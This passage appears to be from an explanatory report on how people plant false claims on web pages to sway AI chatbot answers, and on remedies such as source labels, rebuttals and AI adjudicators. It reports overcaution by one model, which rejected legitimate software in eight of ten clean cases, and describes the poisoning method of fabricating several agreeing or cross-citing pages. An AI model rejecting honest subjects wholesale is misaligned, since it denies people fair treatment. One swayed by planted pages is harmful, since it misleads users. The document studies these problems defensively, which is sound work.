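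Counting sources can also fail because one person can create several of them. Chen and colleagues found that models were more likely to endorse a claim when more distinct sources supported it, but not when the same source was repeated. On average, one page with forged authority succeeded in 14% of cases, three pages that appeared to agree independently in 25%, and three that also cited one another in 37%. An independent source, such as the award organiser's list of winners, would be safer.

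Too much suspicion is also a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the planted claims in the main test, but in a small additional test it rejected legitimate software in eight of ten cases with nothing planted. It could also reject an honest business that it doesn't recognise.

Google now relies partly on the threat of punishment. Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that Google's spam policy covers attempts to manipulate AI answers and that Google may act against the websites involved. The announcement gives no evidence of how well this works, and Google has to notice the manipulation before it can act.

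### Labels and replies

A public label would let a chatbot use what a subject says without presenting it as established fact. If Marchetti's website is the only source for her award, the answer could attribute the award to "the restaurant's own website". Caville and colleagues point out that AI answers often hide this distinction by combining several pages into one recommendation. A label would somewhat reduce an honest owner's credibility, but leaving her out would hurt her far more. None of these experiments measured whether readers would trust a labelled claim less.

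California lets people add a kind of label to disputed health information. If a company refuses to correct the information, the person can add a statement of up to 250 words and ask the company to show it to anyone who receives the information. This helps when neither side can prove its case. It would be a poor remedy for an invented accusation, because a chatbot that added "the owner denies that the city fined her" would still be spreading the accusation.

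Rivals and critics could challenge planted praise, but their replies don't always help. After Germain's test, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article saying that she was the hot dog champion, but the AI still favoured Germain. He thought this was partly because the BBC had published his article about the test, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. Critics should therefore send their replies to an adjudicator who can remove the claim, since publishing another web page may only make the claim more prominent.

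An invitation to reply also burdens honest subjects, since Marchetti might have to spend time defending a genuine award. A developer could limit this by requiring rivals to provide evidence too. Hidden paid editing on Wikipedia and poisoned ratings show that some people would still avoid the official process.

### Can an AI judge these disputes?

Grokipedia is the closest thing to a large trial of an AI adjudicator, but the published analyses of its decisions didn't measure how many were correct. The experiments with planted claims test part of the same skill, since an adjudicator also has to decide whether to believe a source with a stake in the outcome. But no model in those experiments had to rule on a subject's complaint with evidence from both sides.

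When Luo and Chen told models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands, the models recommended the invented brands more often, by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Letting a model reason before answering also made things worse in both models they tested this way. Chen and colleagues had better results with a security prompt, which reduced the success of planted claims but didn't eliminate it. A developer therefore can't assume that telling an AI adjudicator to be careful will make it reliable.

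A proper test would use real disputes whose answers the researchers already knew, with honest and dishonest subjects and different amounts of evidence. It would also need to report results for private people separately. Suppose 20 of 200 disputes come from people with no documents, and half of those people are honest. An AI that decided the other 180 correctly and refused all 20 would be right 95% of the time, even though it turned away all 10 honest people without documents.
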